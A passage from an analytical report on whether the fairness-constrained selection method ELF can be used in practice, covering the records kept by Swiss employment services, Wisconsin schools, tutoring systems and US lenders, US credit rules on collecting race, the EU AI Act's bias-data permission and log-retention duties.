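(The simulation uses the noise for Black youth.) The real effects are close to the weakest nonzero effect that Weber and colleagues simulated, not to the one they used for their main results. Weak effects, for which ELF returned classifiers less often, therefore seem to be the normal case. They also assumed in their simulations that a positive prediction helps everyone, but Swiss job search and employment programs seem to have raised the risk of long-term unemployment by two to three percentage points.

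If predictions have no effect, no classifier can do harm, because each one leaves a group exactly as well off as before. ELF would still nearly always return No Solution Found, as it does when no classifier beats the old one, and the user might wrongly conclude that the available classifiers are dangerous.

### Which records exist

ELF requires five recorded items and the probability of each past prediction. No system examined here provides all of these in usable form.

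| | Switzerland | Wisconsin | Tutoring logs | US consumer lending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | Yes | Yes, over 40 | Estimated proficiency | Yes |
| Label | Long-term unemployment | On-time graduation | Correct answer | Repayment, approved applicants only |
| Sensitive attribute | Gender, citizenship | Race, gender, disability | None used | Race and sex mainly for mortgages |
| Prediction | Caseworker's decision instead | Score and risk label | Choice of exercise | Score and decision |
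| Its probability | Estimated | 0 or 1 | Estimated | Often 0 or 1 |
| Delayed outcome | Employment over 36 months | On-time graduation | None | Later credit record, rarely savings |

The public agencies did well on the items that seem hardest to get. They followed people for years, whatever the decision, because employment offices and schools record these outcomes anyway. A lender has less reason to follow the people it refuses. It may be able to buy their later credit reports, but these show debts and missed payments, not savings. None of the systems logs a decision probability strictly between 0 and 1, although this would be the easiest item to store.

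### Sensitive attributes and the law

Many lenders in the United States do not know an applicant's race because section 1002.5 of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally forbids them to ask about race, color, religion, national origin and sex. The regulation allows exceptions, such as for certain tests of a lender's own compliance. For loans to buy or refinance a main home, section 1002.13 requires the lender to ask about race, ethnicity and sex, though applicants may decline to answer. A separate Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule on data about small-business loans took effect in June 2026 but does not require compliance until January 2028.

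Lenders sometimes guess race from surnames and addresses, and wrong guesses put people in the wrong group. Suppose the true average outcome is 0.565 in group A and 0.62 in group B, and a fifth of the people whom a bank assigns to group A belong to group B. If the errors are unrelated to outcomes, the bank measures an average of 0.576 for group A. If the fairness constraint requires an average of at least 0.57, the bank could approve a classifier that violates it.

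The legal pressure on lenders to examine such outcomes has also weakened. In a final rule that took effect on July 21, 2026, the CFPB removed the "effects test" and now holds that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognize disparate-impact liability, which is liability for a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group (CFPB, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, 2026; CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). The rule also stops lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for special credit programs. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that courts may disagree with the agency's reading of the Act (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework*).

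These changes do not forbid lenders from measuring what happens to each group. But a lender that selects a classifier for its effect on one racial group might be accused of treating applicants differently because of race, even if the classifier never uses race as a feature. ELF's proof does not help answer that accusation.

EU law instead gives developers a limited permission. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the EU's AI Act and entered into force on July 27, 2026. The new Article 4a, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act*, allows providers of high-risk systems to process special categories of personal data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. These categories include ethnic origin, religion and health, but not sex or age. One condition is that other data, such as synthetic data, would not be enough. A bank that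 wants to use ELF has a good argument that it meets this condition, since synthetic records contain no real outcomes. Data-protection law still applies, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, so the bank also needs to justify keeping such data for years.

### Duties to keep logs

The AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, along with many systems used in education, employment and public benefits. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that supply and use them to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, while banks must keep the logs with the documentation required by financial-services law. These duties will not apply to such systems until December 2, 2027, because the Omnibus postponed them, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital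 Omnibus on AI has been published*.

In the United States, section 1002.12 of Regulation B already requires lenders to keep consumer applications and the recorded information used to evaluate them for 25 months after telling the applicant the decision. A lender that deleted its files then would have one month to match them with savings measured two years after the decision. An employment service in the EU that deleted its logs after six months would lose its predictions before it knew who had become long-term unemployed.

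Both periods are minimums, so an institution can keep its logs longer if data-protection law allows. But neither the AI Act nor Regulation B expressly requires it to record the probability with which it made each decision. An institution that wants to use importance weighting later has to store those probabilities on its own initiative.
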